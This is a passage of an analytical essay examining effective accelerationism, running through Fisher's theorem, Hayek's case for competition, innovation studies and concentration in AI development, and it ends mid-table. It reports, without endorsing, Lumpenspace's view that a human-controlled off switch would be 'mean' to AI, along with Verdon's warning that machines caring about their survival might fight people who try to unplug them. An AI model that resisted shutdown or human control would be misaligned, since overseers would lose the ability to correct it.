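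T. H. Huxley, a biologist known for publicly defending Darwin, argued against this idea in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He argued that evolution produced people's cruel impulses as well as their kind ones, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He added that "fittest" only means best suited to present conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, its fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that societies improve morally by combating the "cosmic process" of evolution. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared societies to a garden, where the gardener protects plants that wild growth would otherwise choke.

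An obvious objection to Huxley, which he accepted, is that the gardener is a product of nature too. But this is a bigger problem for Verdon than for Huxley. If everything people do is part of the cosmic process, then a law that slows AI is as natural as a data centre, and the principle of following the universe doesn't rule anything out.

### Persistence as the measure of good

Verdon's best answer starts from pleasure and pain rather than from the trend. Effective altruists, he says, tend to count "hedons", or units of pleasure, whereas he asks what purpose pleasure and pain serve. Pain warns an organism that it may be about to die. The pain of a break-up, he told Hsu, reflects a lower chance of passing on one's genes or ideas. On this view, feelings are an organism's "biased and noisy" running estimate of its chances of persisting.

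Anyone who maximises an estimate, instead of the thing it estimates, will end up in cases where the estimate is wrong. Verdon's examples are slot machines, drugs, endless scrolling on TikTok and "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's reward system directly. He told Fridman that these feel good for a while and then cause decay and death, because the person stops being productive. He would rather measure persistence itself. Whatever lasts must capture free energy, so he measures civilisations on the Kardashev scale. He calls this scale objective and hard to game, unlike gross domestic product, which is measured in currencies whose value changes.

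He also wants a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, because he thinks whether machines are conscious will soon be a serious question. He compares people who accuse him of neglecting humans to those who scolded Galileo for saying the Earth was not at the centre of the universe.

This is a better argument than the appeal to the universe's will, and Moore's test doesn't refute it. "Water" and "H₂O" don't mean the same thing either, and a Roman could sensibly have wondered whether water was H₂O, though it is. Verdon could say that goodness has likewise turned out to be persistence, even if that isn't what people meant by the word. But chemists could identify water with H₂O because doing so explained what people already knew about water, such as how it freezes and what it dissolves. Persistence would similarly have to explain what people already know about which things are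 good and bad.

The step from "pain evolved as a warning" to "pain matters only as a warning" is doubtful. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it helped spread the parents' genes, but a mother who learns this doesn't start caring about her genes instead of her child. Spencer held almost the same theory as Verdon, that pleasure and pain track what helps and harms the organism, and still treated pleasure as the point of living.

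The wireheading example doesn't support valuing energy use either. Someone who cares about the total pleasure in a life already has a reason to avoid drugs that ruin it. People who still recoil from a lifetime of perfect, harmless wireheading usually object that it would leave out friendship, achievement or contact with reality, and few would object that it uses too little energy.

In many cases, persistence and welfare don't go together. Farming has made chickens the most numerous birds on Earth, but most of them lead short and unpleasant lives. Verdon gives a better example himself. When Hsu asked him for his nightmare, he described a world government with a single AI that understands people well enough to "engineer consent for anything", so that democracy becomes an illusion. He said he would rather die than let it happen. He added that such a society would stagnate and that an asteroid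 might eventually wipe it out, which are objections about persistence. But he also said that it is "no way to live", and that objection would apply even if the regime could deflect asteroids and kept increasing its energy supply.

Verdon also leaves unclear what is supposed to persist. He doesn't mean individuals, since he told Fridman "I am for death", arguing that companies, empires and people must all die for the whole to keep adapting. He told Hsu that he is trying to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation. In the same conversation he described a trade-off: a species that stays as it is will lose its fitness and die out, while one that changes quickly loses its resemblance to what it was. If a civilisation survives only by turning into something that shares nothing with its former self, we can't use coherence time to decide whether it has persisted. Towards the end of the interview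 he named another "ultimate good", the total intelligence of a civilisation, which he calculates by multiplying the power it uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt.

Energy capture is easier to measure, but it can be gamed. A country could raise its total by building power stations and connecting them to giant heaters in the desert. Verdon avoids this by counting only energy that goes towards the "sustenance and growth" of civilisation, but then somebody has to judge which uses count. Hsu described the goal to him as a scenario in which aliens visit the solar system and find its inhabitants capturing half the sun's energy and sending huge ships to other stars. Verdon agreed that this was what e/acc wants. By the Kardashev formula such a civilisation would score about 2.03, against 0.73 for humanity today, but the score does not measure whether anyone in it is happy, free or conscious.

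Verdon's measure has some merit. Societies that can feed, heat and defend themselves are usually better to live in than those that can't, and he often argues for AI by promising longer lives and a better quality of life. But used this way, energy and persistence are rough signals of something else people care about.

### The inevitability dilemma

Accelerationists often say that nobody can stop growth. If so, it hardly matters whether growth is good. Verdon told Fridman that people have to obey thermodynamics, just as they have to obey gravity, whether or not they believe in it. Yet he told Hsu that the world is "way more steerable than you think", and that without his movement's campaign against over-regulation there would have been "pretty bad outcomes". Andreessen writes that the upward spiral of markets and technology "never ends", but a few lines later he defines accelerationism as the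 "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, meant to ensure that the spiral continues.

These claims don't fit together well. If nothing can stop acceleration, there is no point in urging it, and the safety laws that accelerationists oppose do no harm. If laws can slow it down, people have a choice, and they need a reason to choose speed other than the trend itself. Gravity is a poor comparison for the same reason. Engineers have to account for it, but they still build aeroplanes and water towers, and the existence of gravity is no reason to want everything as low as possible.

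Marxists faced the same objection in the 1890s. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why anyone would organise a party to bring about a revolution that was bound to happen, since nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered that human action helps cause revolutions but not eclipses. Accelerationists can similarly say that technology advances because people build it, and that campaigners influence whether they do. This explains why campaigning makes sense, but it also implies that technology could stop advancing if enough people refused to build it.

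Verdon has a version of this problem with "hyperstition", a word from Land's Warwick circle for a belief that helps make itself true. He thinks that dwelling on AI catastrophe makes it likelier and that optimism makes good futures likelier, which gives him a reason to spread optimism. But if the future depends on what people believe about it, it isn't inevitable.

His most workable reply, which underlies "accelerate or die", is that humanity as a whole will press on, and each person, company or country can choose only whether to take part.

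This is consistent, and it may well describe the position of a single company or a small country. But it gives them only a self-interested reason to press on, which applies only as long as others do. If everybody speeds up because they expect everybody else to, the outcome is inevitable only in the way a bank run is. So the argument depends on whether rival governments could verify a pause, which thermodynamics has no bearing on.

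It isn't clear that those who hold back fade out. Hsu joked that people who dislike the future can always join the Amish, the Christian communities in North America that reject much modern technology. The Amish have grown from roughly 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now, mostly because they have large families. Verdon claims that technology enthusiasts have a "literal evolutionary advantage", but the richest and most technologically advanced societies have so few children that Andreessen worries about their shrinking populations. The Amish rely on the hospitals and army of the country around them, though, and have little say in how it is run. Verdon has a point if "die" means losing influence, but the evidence so far is against him if it means dying out.

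### Who inherits the future

The question of what should persist matters most when the successor might not be human. Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, accepts that prospect. He argues that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent offshoots of themselves out of fear. He told Hsu that he expects people to take every available path: some will stay as they are and die out, some will alter their genes with the help of AI, and some will merge with machines. He also expects purely synthetic beings with no human anchor. He says he is "at peace" with all of them.

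Even by his own values, this is safe only if the synthetic beings are conscious. In the *Notes* he wants to spread "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, as though the two always occurred together. If intelligence can exist without consciousness, machines with no inner life could capture a galaxy's energy, and the consciousness he values would be gone. His only answer to this risk is the unsupported claim that such "zombies" would lose out in evolution. Computers beat every human at chess and presumably feel nothing, so at least some things people do consciously can be done without consciousness.

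Land never promised that humans would be around to benefit from growth. He writes that capitalism "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". In 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", the line that opens d'Ancona's profile of him, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In a 2013 e-flux essay, Alex Williams recalled that Land praised underground dance music, in which he heard "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor".

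Andreessen, by contrast, calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". He hopes for 50 billion people or more, with AI making each worker more productive and so better paid. His optimism rests on a prediction about wages and prices that could be wrong. Vincent Lê's *The No-Human Future* (Aeon, June 2026) describes two mistaken versions of accelerationism, that of the violent far right and the hope that technology will lift humanity to near-paradise. This is surely right as an account of Land, but it doesn't show that Andreessen is mistaken about technology, since he can borrow a phrase from Land without accepting the philosophy. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) looks for a position between Land and Andreessen. It treats Land as the sharpest thinker of accelerationism and calls for a new moral framework that can answer his arguments without giving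 up human agency.

Other supporters of fast AI welcome the replacement of humans and have no interest in thermodynamics. One is Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer who says he is on "Team Intelligence". Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, questioned him in 2026 in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. Lumpenspace put the chance that no biological humans will be left at close to 30 per cent, probably within two generations, and was fine with it. He said they would be "superseded", not eliminated, and that monkeys share very few of the things he values about humanity. He thought the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it was close to zero.

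Shapira thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2050. But he calls himself a transhumanist and could accept a "worthy successor", such as digital descendants of people. He objects that people who talk about worthy successors end up endorsing whatever wins, even if it is more like a cancer.

They disagreed mainly about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Shapira believes it, so he thinks a brilliant machine might want nothing except paperclips, or copies of itself. Lumpenspace agreed that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless and denied that any mind clever enough to make one would want to, because it's "boring". He gave three main reasons:

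- Goals become more varied and more open to revision as one goes from a thermostat to an ant, a cat and a person.
- A machine that wanted only copies of itself would lose to a machine that wanted intelligence.
- Improving oneself changes what one wants, so a fixed and stupid goal wouldn't survive the process.

Shapira had a good answer to the claim about competition. A machine whose goal is to copy itself also has reason to become intelligent, because intelligence helps it make more copies. It could run research laboratories, post intelligent guards at its borders, and fill the space in between with dumb copies. Such a machine would also score very highly on Verdon's measures, since it would last and capture a great deal of energy, yet neither he nor Shapira saw any value in it.

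The comparison of animals is weaker than it looks, because the same evolutionary process produced the ant, the cat and the person, while engineers are building AI by a different one. Researchers could study whether self-improvement changes the goals of AI systems. Lumpenspace said that the goals of current models become more varied as the models get smarter, but he offered no measurements. Even if he is right, the new goals would not necessarily be good.

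Lumpenspace appealed to history. He said that our remote ancestors would have been horrified by a modern city, and that he is glad they had no chance to fix our values to match theirs. Shapira guessed that at least a fifth of all the people who have ever lived would approve of modern life on the whole if someone described it to them. Neither can test how those people would react, and Lumpenspace's gladness proves little. Whoever inherits the world is likely to prefer its own values to those of the beings it replaced, and a machine that wanted only to make copies of itself would be just as glad that nobody had stopped it. Lumpenspace also said that the successor's values may be incomprehensible to humans and may look horrible to us. If so, it's hard to see how he can be nearly certain that they will be worth having.

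These differences would matter if a legislature proposed requiring every advanced AI system to have an off switch that people control. Andreessen opposes most AI regulation, but his claim that people will always be the masters of their machines gives him a reason to want the switch to work. Lumpenspace thinks it would be "really, really mean" to hobble something capable of more beauty than us just because we want to understand it. Verdon says he wants humans and machines to bargain as companies and countries do, and he is interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines as well as the reverse. He also warned Hsu that if machines come to care about their survival, a human subculture bent on unplugging them will start the war it fears. Some of Verdon's admirers would go more slowly. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) grants that minds will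 eventually have to leave biology behind, but argues that humans themselves should settle the solar system this century. Land would have no advice for the legislators, because he thinks that by the time people agree to act on the process, acting will take too long.

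## Does variety make a society adapt faster?

The *Notes* use a theorem from genetics to support the premise that variety and competition work better than central control. Beff concludes from the theorem that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability", and Verdon told Hsu that variance limits how fast any population can improve. The premise doesn't depend on thermodynamics or on any view about who should inherit the future.

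### Fisher's theorem

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. Its simplest form describes a population made up of several types, each growing at its own steady rate:

d(mean growth rate)/dt = variance of growth rates

The left side is how fast the average growth rate rises. The variance is the average squared distance of the growth rates from their mean, with each type weighted by its share of the population. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) gives a short proof. Each type's share changes at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its growth rate and the average, so types that grow faster than average gain share. Multiplying each type's change in share by its growth rate and adding up the results gives the variance.

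Suppose three types start in equal numbers and grow at 1, 2 and 3 per cent a year. They could be strains of bacteria, firms or methods of farming. In the first year the fastest type gains a third of a percentage point of the population and the slowest loses as much, so mean growth rises by about 0.0067 percentage points. That is the variance, 0.000067 when the growth rates are written as fractions. Over three centuries the population changes like this:

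| Year | Share of slowest | Share of middle | Share of fastest | Mean growth | Yearly rise in mean growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00% | 0.0067 points |
| 100 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 2.58% | 0.0042 points |
| 200 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 2.85% | 0.0016 points |
| 300 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 2.95% | 0.0005 points |

The population improves by losing its variety. By year 300 it improves at about a twelfth of its original speed, because there is little variety left to select from, and its growth rate can never exceed 3 per cent, the rate of the type that was best at the start. *The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) describes variance as the fuel of this kind of evolution, which stops unless innovation or mutation supplies more. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020)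 adds a term for new mutations to Fisher's formula.

The *Notes* praise "higher variance marketplaces and competition" together, as if they were the same thing. In Fisher's equation, competition turns variety into improvement and leaves less variety behind. A society that wants both needs a steady supply of new types, which might come from new firms, publicly funded research or people who leave one company to start another. The theorem gives no reason to expect that supply to continue.

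The theorem's equation is exact only for continuous growth. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) derives the version for separate generations, in which the variance is divided by the mean. If three equal types leave one, two and three offspring each, the variance is 2/3 and the mean is 2, so the mean rises by 1/3 in one generation. For growth of a few per cent a year, this correction hardly matters.

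The condition that growth rates stay constant matters much more. If they change as the population changes, mean growth can fall even while selection works as Fisher described. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) gives the example of a population in which every individual does better by being selfish. Selection favours the selfish, so everyone ends up with more selfish neighbours and average fitness drops.

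The same could happen among firms. Suppose that when nearly all firms are scrupulous, they grow at 2 per cent a year and the few ruthless ones grow at 3 per cent. Suppose also that every firm's growth rate falls steadily as ruthlessness spreads, by 2 percentage points in all. The ruthless firms always grow one point faster than the others, so they take over, and then every firm grows at 1 per cent. Selection raises mean growth by 1 point over the whole process, at exactly the rate in Fisher's equation, but the worsening conditions lower it by 2 points.

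*Causal attribution by the chain rule* explains that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from shifting gene frequencies, with the context held constant. He expected the rest to be negative much of the time. For example, faster foxes are no better fed if hares get faster too. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes his view that changes in rival and associated species probably matter more than changes in climate, and that a deteriorating environment would roughly cancel the gains from selection.

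Unlike competition between foxes and hares, competition between firms can benefit everyone else even when no firm gets ahead, provided that the firms compete by offering something people want. When two phone makers improve their phones to keep up with each other, they may not grow any faster, but their customers get better phones.

Baez also proves a weaker theorem that holds when growth rates depend on the whole population. In this version, the variance equals the square of the speed at which the mix of types changes, measured with a distance that Fisher also invented. Baez concludes that variance may not cause progress "but it does cause change". This is a more accurate summary of the mathematics than the one in the *Notes*.

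### How strongly do markets select?

Economists have applied the theorem to companies for decades. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, used it to model a population of competing firms. Andersen and Holm prefer a more general equation by George Price, an American who worked on the mathematics of evolution in the 1970s. It splits the change in any average, such as the productivity of an industry, into two parts:

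total change = selection effect + change within members

The selection effect is the variance multiplied by the intensity of selection, which measures how much faster members grow when they have more of the quality in question. If being productive doesn't help a firm grow, selection won't make the industry more productive, however much its firms differ.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, compared value added per employee with sales growth at 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Productivity varied widely. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as one a standard deviation below it. But in all four countries, more productive firms grew only a little faster. Industries became more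 productive mainly because individual firms improved, and less because market selection shifted business from worse firms to better ones. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2009), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found that more efficient Italian and French firms earned persistently higher profits but hardly grew faster. According to Dosi and colleagues, differences in productivity in that study accounted for only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in growth.

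These studies probably understate selection. Dosi and colleagues left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, their American data covered only listed companies, and they could not tell whether a firm that vanished from the records had gone bankrupt. They cite an estimate that about half of new firms close within five years. Andersen and Holm add that managers may improve their firms because they fear losing out to rivals, so some of the learning inside firms may be an indirect effect of selection. Still, the evidence suggests that the process in Fisher's equation is a minor part of how industries improve.

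This weakens one of Verdon's arguments about governments. He said on Hsu's podcast that companies with bad cultures die out, but governments survive their mistakes and so become "less plastic" and make worse policy. Voters can't bankrupt a ministry, but unproductive companies also survive for years, and the firms that improve mostly do so by learning, which public bodies can do too. A footnote in the *Notes* suggests exposing governments to selection as well, through an archipelago of "network states", communities founded online that would compete for members and capital.

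### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economic case for competition comes mainly from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner could know enough to allocate resources as well as a market, which many economists then thought possible, because much of the relevant knowledge is never written down. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will be free next month. Such facts soon go out of date, and they are lost when officials combine them into statistics. He argued that decisions therefore have to be left to the "man on the spot".

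That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply that information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Tin buyers everywhere then use less of it, and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argued that competition, like a race, is worth holding only because nobody knows the result in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which products people will want or who can make them most cheaply, and people often can't even list their own skills until the market shows them what is in demand. He admitted that the costs of competition are considerable, but thought it unfair to compare markets with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach.

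Andreessen and Verdon restate Hayek in stronger terms. Andreessen calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and says that the centre of an economy "knows nothing". Verdon puts the point in terms of computing. He told Hsu that a central authority, however clever, can take only so many samples of its surroundings and process only so much. The *Notes* add that even total surveillance wouldn't make central planning work, because planners would still have to use models simple enough for humans to understand.

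Better computers weaken Verdon's version more than Hayek's. Limits on processing shrink as computers improve, and a planner with advanced AI would not be restricted to models that humans can understand. Hayek's point still holds, because much of the knowledge he describes doesn't exist until people have a reason to look for it.

Verdon also told Hsu it has been "proven" that absolutely centralised control doesn't scale. Hayek was more careful, saying nobody can test how well competition works in the cases where it matters, because that would require already knowing everything there was to discover. One can only compare societies, and he thought history clearly favoured those that relied on competition. This comparison is strong evidence against running a whole economy from one office, which is what he meant by planning. It can't settle whether AI developers should have to test a model before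 releasing it, because the rich market economies that do so well in it also license medicines and certify aircraft.

A safety regulator needs much less knowledge than a planner. An inspector who crash-tests cars doesn't have to know how many cars people want, or in which colours. Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge, "suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", though he added that choosing the experts is also a problem. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is closer to a scientific question than to Hayek's example of local knowledge, knowing where a half-empty steamer is. But a developer's own engineers usually know more about how their model behaves than any official does. That is a reason to put inspectors inside the company, and perhaps to leave technical choices to the engineers.

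The engineers' knowledge leads to good decisions only if the company bears the consequences. When tin is expensive, its users are careful because they have to pay for it. The price of an AI subscription doesn't include the damage the model might do to people who never bought it, unless the law makes the developer pay. Witt (2013) argues in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that because nobody can predict the consequences of innovation, nobody can assume that competition to innovate serves the common good. Hayek's premise that the results of competition are unpredictable is therefore a reason for caution as well as for freedom.

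Hayek's argument is strongest against rules that decide in advance who may build AI or what people may use it for. He asked readers to imagine that only people approved by the authorities could produce a good. Officials would never see the better or cheaper versions that excluded people would have made, so they would underestimate how much harm the rule did.

### Exploration and parallel research

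Verdon's contrast between exploration and exploitation comes from the study of decisions under uncertainty. The standard example is a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Trying a machine other than the best one found so far usually loses money on that play, but it may reveal a better machine for later plays.

Suppose a known method earns 10 a year. An untried one has a 1 in 10 chance of earning 20 a year and otherwise earns 5. Its average is 6.5, so trying it for a year costs 3.5. The trial also gives a 1 in 10 chance of earning an extra 10 in every later year, which is worth 1 a year on average. The trial therefore pays if the user has at least four more years to benefit. A society has a long future, so it should try many methods that earn less on average in the trial year.

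This reasoning depends on the user being able to go back to the old method. If the first trial commits the user to the new method for good, the choice is between 10 a year and an average of 6.5, so exploring is a mistake over any length of time.

Verdon describes a free market as many "walkers" exploring the landscape of ideas at once and discovering new branches of technology. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the American economist Richard Nelson had explained when such parallel exploration is worthwhile. Engineers' early estimates of a design's cost are often badly wrong, and the early stages of development are usually cheap compared with the later ones. Nelson argued that in such cases a sponsor should start several designs in parallel and choose between them after learning from the early work what each can do.

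Suppose the final costs of competing designs follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of $20 million. On average, the cheaper of two designs will cost $11 million less than a single design, the cheapest of four $21 million less and the cheapest of a hundred $50 million less. If it costs $2 million to develop each design far enough to compare them, the sponsor should try six, or three if the standard deviation is only $10 million. Verdon is therefore right that variance has value when people can pick the best result, and that its value grows as the spread widens.

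But a single sponsor can also create this kind of variety, without competing companies. Nelson worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and he was thinking of a sponsor such as the military. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, a government programme, pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once, as well as producing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work.

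Competing companies don't always produce variety either. Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that he expects the AI industry to be stuck for a while in a "local optimum", meaning a solution that is better than similar ones but worse than some very different one. Developers run similar models on similar chips, and the supply of electricity limits how far they can expand. He hopes that new kinds of computer, including those his company is developing, will start the next cycle. His company is an example of the exploration he praises, but if he is right about the rest of the industry, fierce competition has mostly led it to exploit one approach.

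### Does competition produce innovation?

The best-known test of whether competition leads firms to innovate is *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They studied British companies, treated an industry as more competitive if its profit margins were thinner, and measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Because innovation also affects margins, they used outside events that changed competition, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the creation of the European single market.

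Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, in an inverted U that peaked near the middle of the sample. The proposed explanation is that competition has two opposing effects. In industries where firms are level with each other, it leads them to innovate more, because pulling ahead brings higher profits. In industries with a clear leader, it leads the firms far behind to innovate less, because catching up would earn them little. Moderate competition therefore produces the most innovation, at least where both kinds of industry are common.

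Later studies disagree about the shape of the relationship between competition and innovation. Aamir Hashmi (2013) applied a similar test to listed American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship. He suggested that the results differed because British firms had been closer to each other in technology than American ones. Juan Correa (2012) went back to the British data and found that more competition went with more innovation until the early 1980s, but not afterwards.

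Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) studied the rapid rise in imports from China and found that European firms facing more Chinese competition innovated more and adopted more computers. In the United States, however, David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that patenting fell in the industries more exposed to Chinese imports. The fall was larger among firms that were initially less profitable, roughly as Aghion's account of discouraged laggards would predict.

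Competition does not consistently increase or reduce innovation, though the claim that it spurs firms with similar technology has held up fairly well. Several leading AI developers release models of similar ability within months of each other, so on this evidence competition probably speeds up their progress. But patent counts measure how much firms invent, not whether their inventions differ, so a dozen firms racing to improve the same product would score well.

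### Can a society keep variety and avoid catastrophe?

Nelson's sponsor benefits from a wide spread because the sponsor can discard the bad designs. Of a hundred draws from a bell curve, the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst is 2.5 below it. A wider spread makes both more extreme, so it has a downside if everyone has to live with the worst result as well as the best.

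This is the problem behind Hsu's objection that a society could keep its variance and reduce only the risk of the worst outcomes. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade" without losing the breakthroughs too, and compared society to a material that cracks under changing loads if it is too stiff.

Fisher's equation doesn't support Verdon here. Suppose a regulator in the three-type example bans the slowest type at the start. The variance falls by more than half, so mean growth rises more slowly. But it starts at 2.5 per cent instead of 2 and stays higher at every date (2.73 per cent against 2.58 after 100 years), and its ceiling is still 3 per cent. Andersen and Holm distinguish selection that moves the average, as this ban does, from stabilising selection, which removes outliers on both sides. Verdon treats all safety rules as stabilising.

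The example favors Hsu's case because the dangerous technology in it grows slowly. A real one might be the most popular product on the market until it does harm. In that case selection would spread it, and only someone outside the market could remove it.

Verdon's own examples of useful variance also involve limited losses. He compared San Francisco's startup accelerators, where a few extreme successes pay for many failures, with groups that try to control outcomes. He also pointed out that people who take calculated risks in the stock market grow richer than those who stay out of it. But a startup investor can lose only the investment, and bankruptcy law usually lets a founder whose company fails start another. These limits are a large part of why people fund so many strange companies.

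Verdon has a better case where nobody can tell in advance which projects will lead to breakthroughs and which to disasters. Suppose one of 100 proposed AI projects would lead to a great breakthrough and another to a disaster, and a regulator blocks the ten that look most dangerous. If the regulator's test catches the disaster four times in five, and the breakthrough looks no more dangerous than an average project, the rule removes 80 per cent of the danger and only about 10 per cent of the breakthroughs. If breakthroughs look just as dangerous as disasters, it removes 80 per cent of both. Verdon's claim that the trade is impossible assumes that AI is always like the second case. Some research may be, such as work on viruses that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon. But he gave Hsu no evidence that this is true of AI in general, and it isn't obvious that a model that writes better software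 or reads X-rays more accurately must also be able to escape its developers' control.

How far a failure spreads also matters. If 100 firms each have an independent 1 per cent chance of going bankrupt in a given year, on average one of them fails. Its owners, staff and creditors lose, its rivals take its customers, and the other 99 may learn from its mistake. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is practically zero, so having many firms makes the economy safer.

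If 100 AI developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a harm that reaches everyone, there is again one failure a year on average, but now a single failure harms everyone. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten developers it is about 10 per cent, and with one developer it is 1 per cent. Over ten years, the chance with ten developers is also about 63 per cent.

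The 1 per cent yearly chance of failure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true figure. With 100 developers, each one's chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000 to keep the chance that at least one fails at 1 per cent a year. The chances may also not be independent. If every developer had a 1 per cent chance but used the same method with the same hidden flaw, they would all fail together or not at all, and the chance of any failure could be as low as 1 per cent. Variety would then raise both the chance that at least one developer fails and the chance that at least one succeeds spectacularly.

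Verdon would probably answer that developers can protect people from each other's failures. He said on Hsu's podcast that the antidote to harmful uses of AI is better AI, which strengthens the computer systems and biological defences that attackers target. If the other developers stopped nine out of ten such harms before they spread, the combined risk from 100 developers would fall from 63 per cent to about 10. A large, varied group could then be safer than a small one without defences, but only if defence keeps up with attack. Each developer's chance of failing may also rise with the number of rivals, since a company in a race has less time for testing.

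None of this requires a regulator to direct research. A rule could cover only harms that reach everyone and leave developers free to try anything else, even if they go bankrupt. That seems compatible with Verdon's own model of good regulation, the central bank's single interest rate, although he says no AI rule proposed so far has the right scope. A cap on the yearly chance of such a harm would also be a single number, but that chance is hard to measure. Central banks get new inflation figures every month, while no comparable figures exist for the chance that an AI developer will cause a disaster.

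## Would an open market keep AI power spread out?

Accelerationists want many groups to build AI, and most of them expect competition to keep it that way. Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", arguing that a seller whose customers stay away either learns or goes out of business. Verdon, who considers a large gap in AI capability the greatest danger, trusts the market less. He told Hsu that people should close such gaps by contributing to open source and joining "alternative labs", which would be unnecessary if competition closed them on its own.

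Market discipline drives out bad sellers, but it doesn't determine how many good ones remain. Selection can reduce variety as easily in a market as in a flask of bacteria.

### Why a few developers pull ahead

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $5 per user per year to run, and 200 million people want one. A single developer can cover its costs in a year by charging each user $15. If two developers each train such a model and split the users equally, each must charge $25. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two can. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, while competition just behind the frontier is likely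 to be intense.

If fixed costs stayed the same, growth in the market would nearly erase the advantage of size. With 2 billion users, the two prices would be $6 and $7. But the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in some industries fixed costs grow with the market. Where buyers care about quality and firms can raise it by spending more in advance, firms respond to a bigger market by spending more, so the industry stays concentrated however large it becomes. AI looks like such an industry. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Sutton's theory predicts a few large developers, but not necessarily a monopoly.

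The supply of chips also tends to concentrate AI power. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of their total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. By March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the sample covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Developers with many users also collect more evidence of where their models fail. Rich developers can outbid the rest for the few researchers who have run very large training projects.

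Some left-wing critics conclude that right-wing accelerationism produces the monopolies it claims to oppose. The Chinese scholar Lu Zhoulai argues this in a lecture, Lu (2026), *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点*. Railways and electricity took decades to build, giving societies time to adjust their institutions, whereas a few companies on the American West Coast came to control models, computing power and data within several years. Srnicek, co-author of the left accelerationists' manifesto, told the podcast The Blockchain Socialist that AI is consolidating big technology companies' existing power. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was a giant ten years ago, counts against his claim. But Anthropic distributes its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the older giants earn money from its success.

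Other forces spread capability out. Customers can switch models in minutes, researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and developers can learn a good deal from rivals' published work and model outputs. Nvidia also gains from having many customers, since a single dominant developer could bargain down its prices.

### How a small lead can grow

Whether these forces keep rivals close depends partly on whether AI progress is faster than exponential. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than that, a developer that is slightly ahead becomes more powerful relative to the others.

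A simple model makes the difference visible. Let x be a developer's capability, and let one developer start at 1.2 and another at 1.0. If dx/dt = x, both grow exponentially and the leader stays 1.2 times as capable for ever. Now suppose that each gain helps more with the next one, so that dx/dt = x². The solution is x = 1/(1/x₀ − t), where x₀ is the starting value:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's ratio |
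| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

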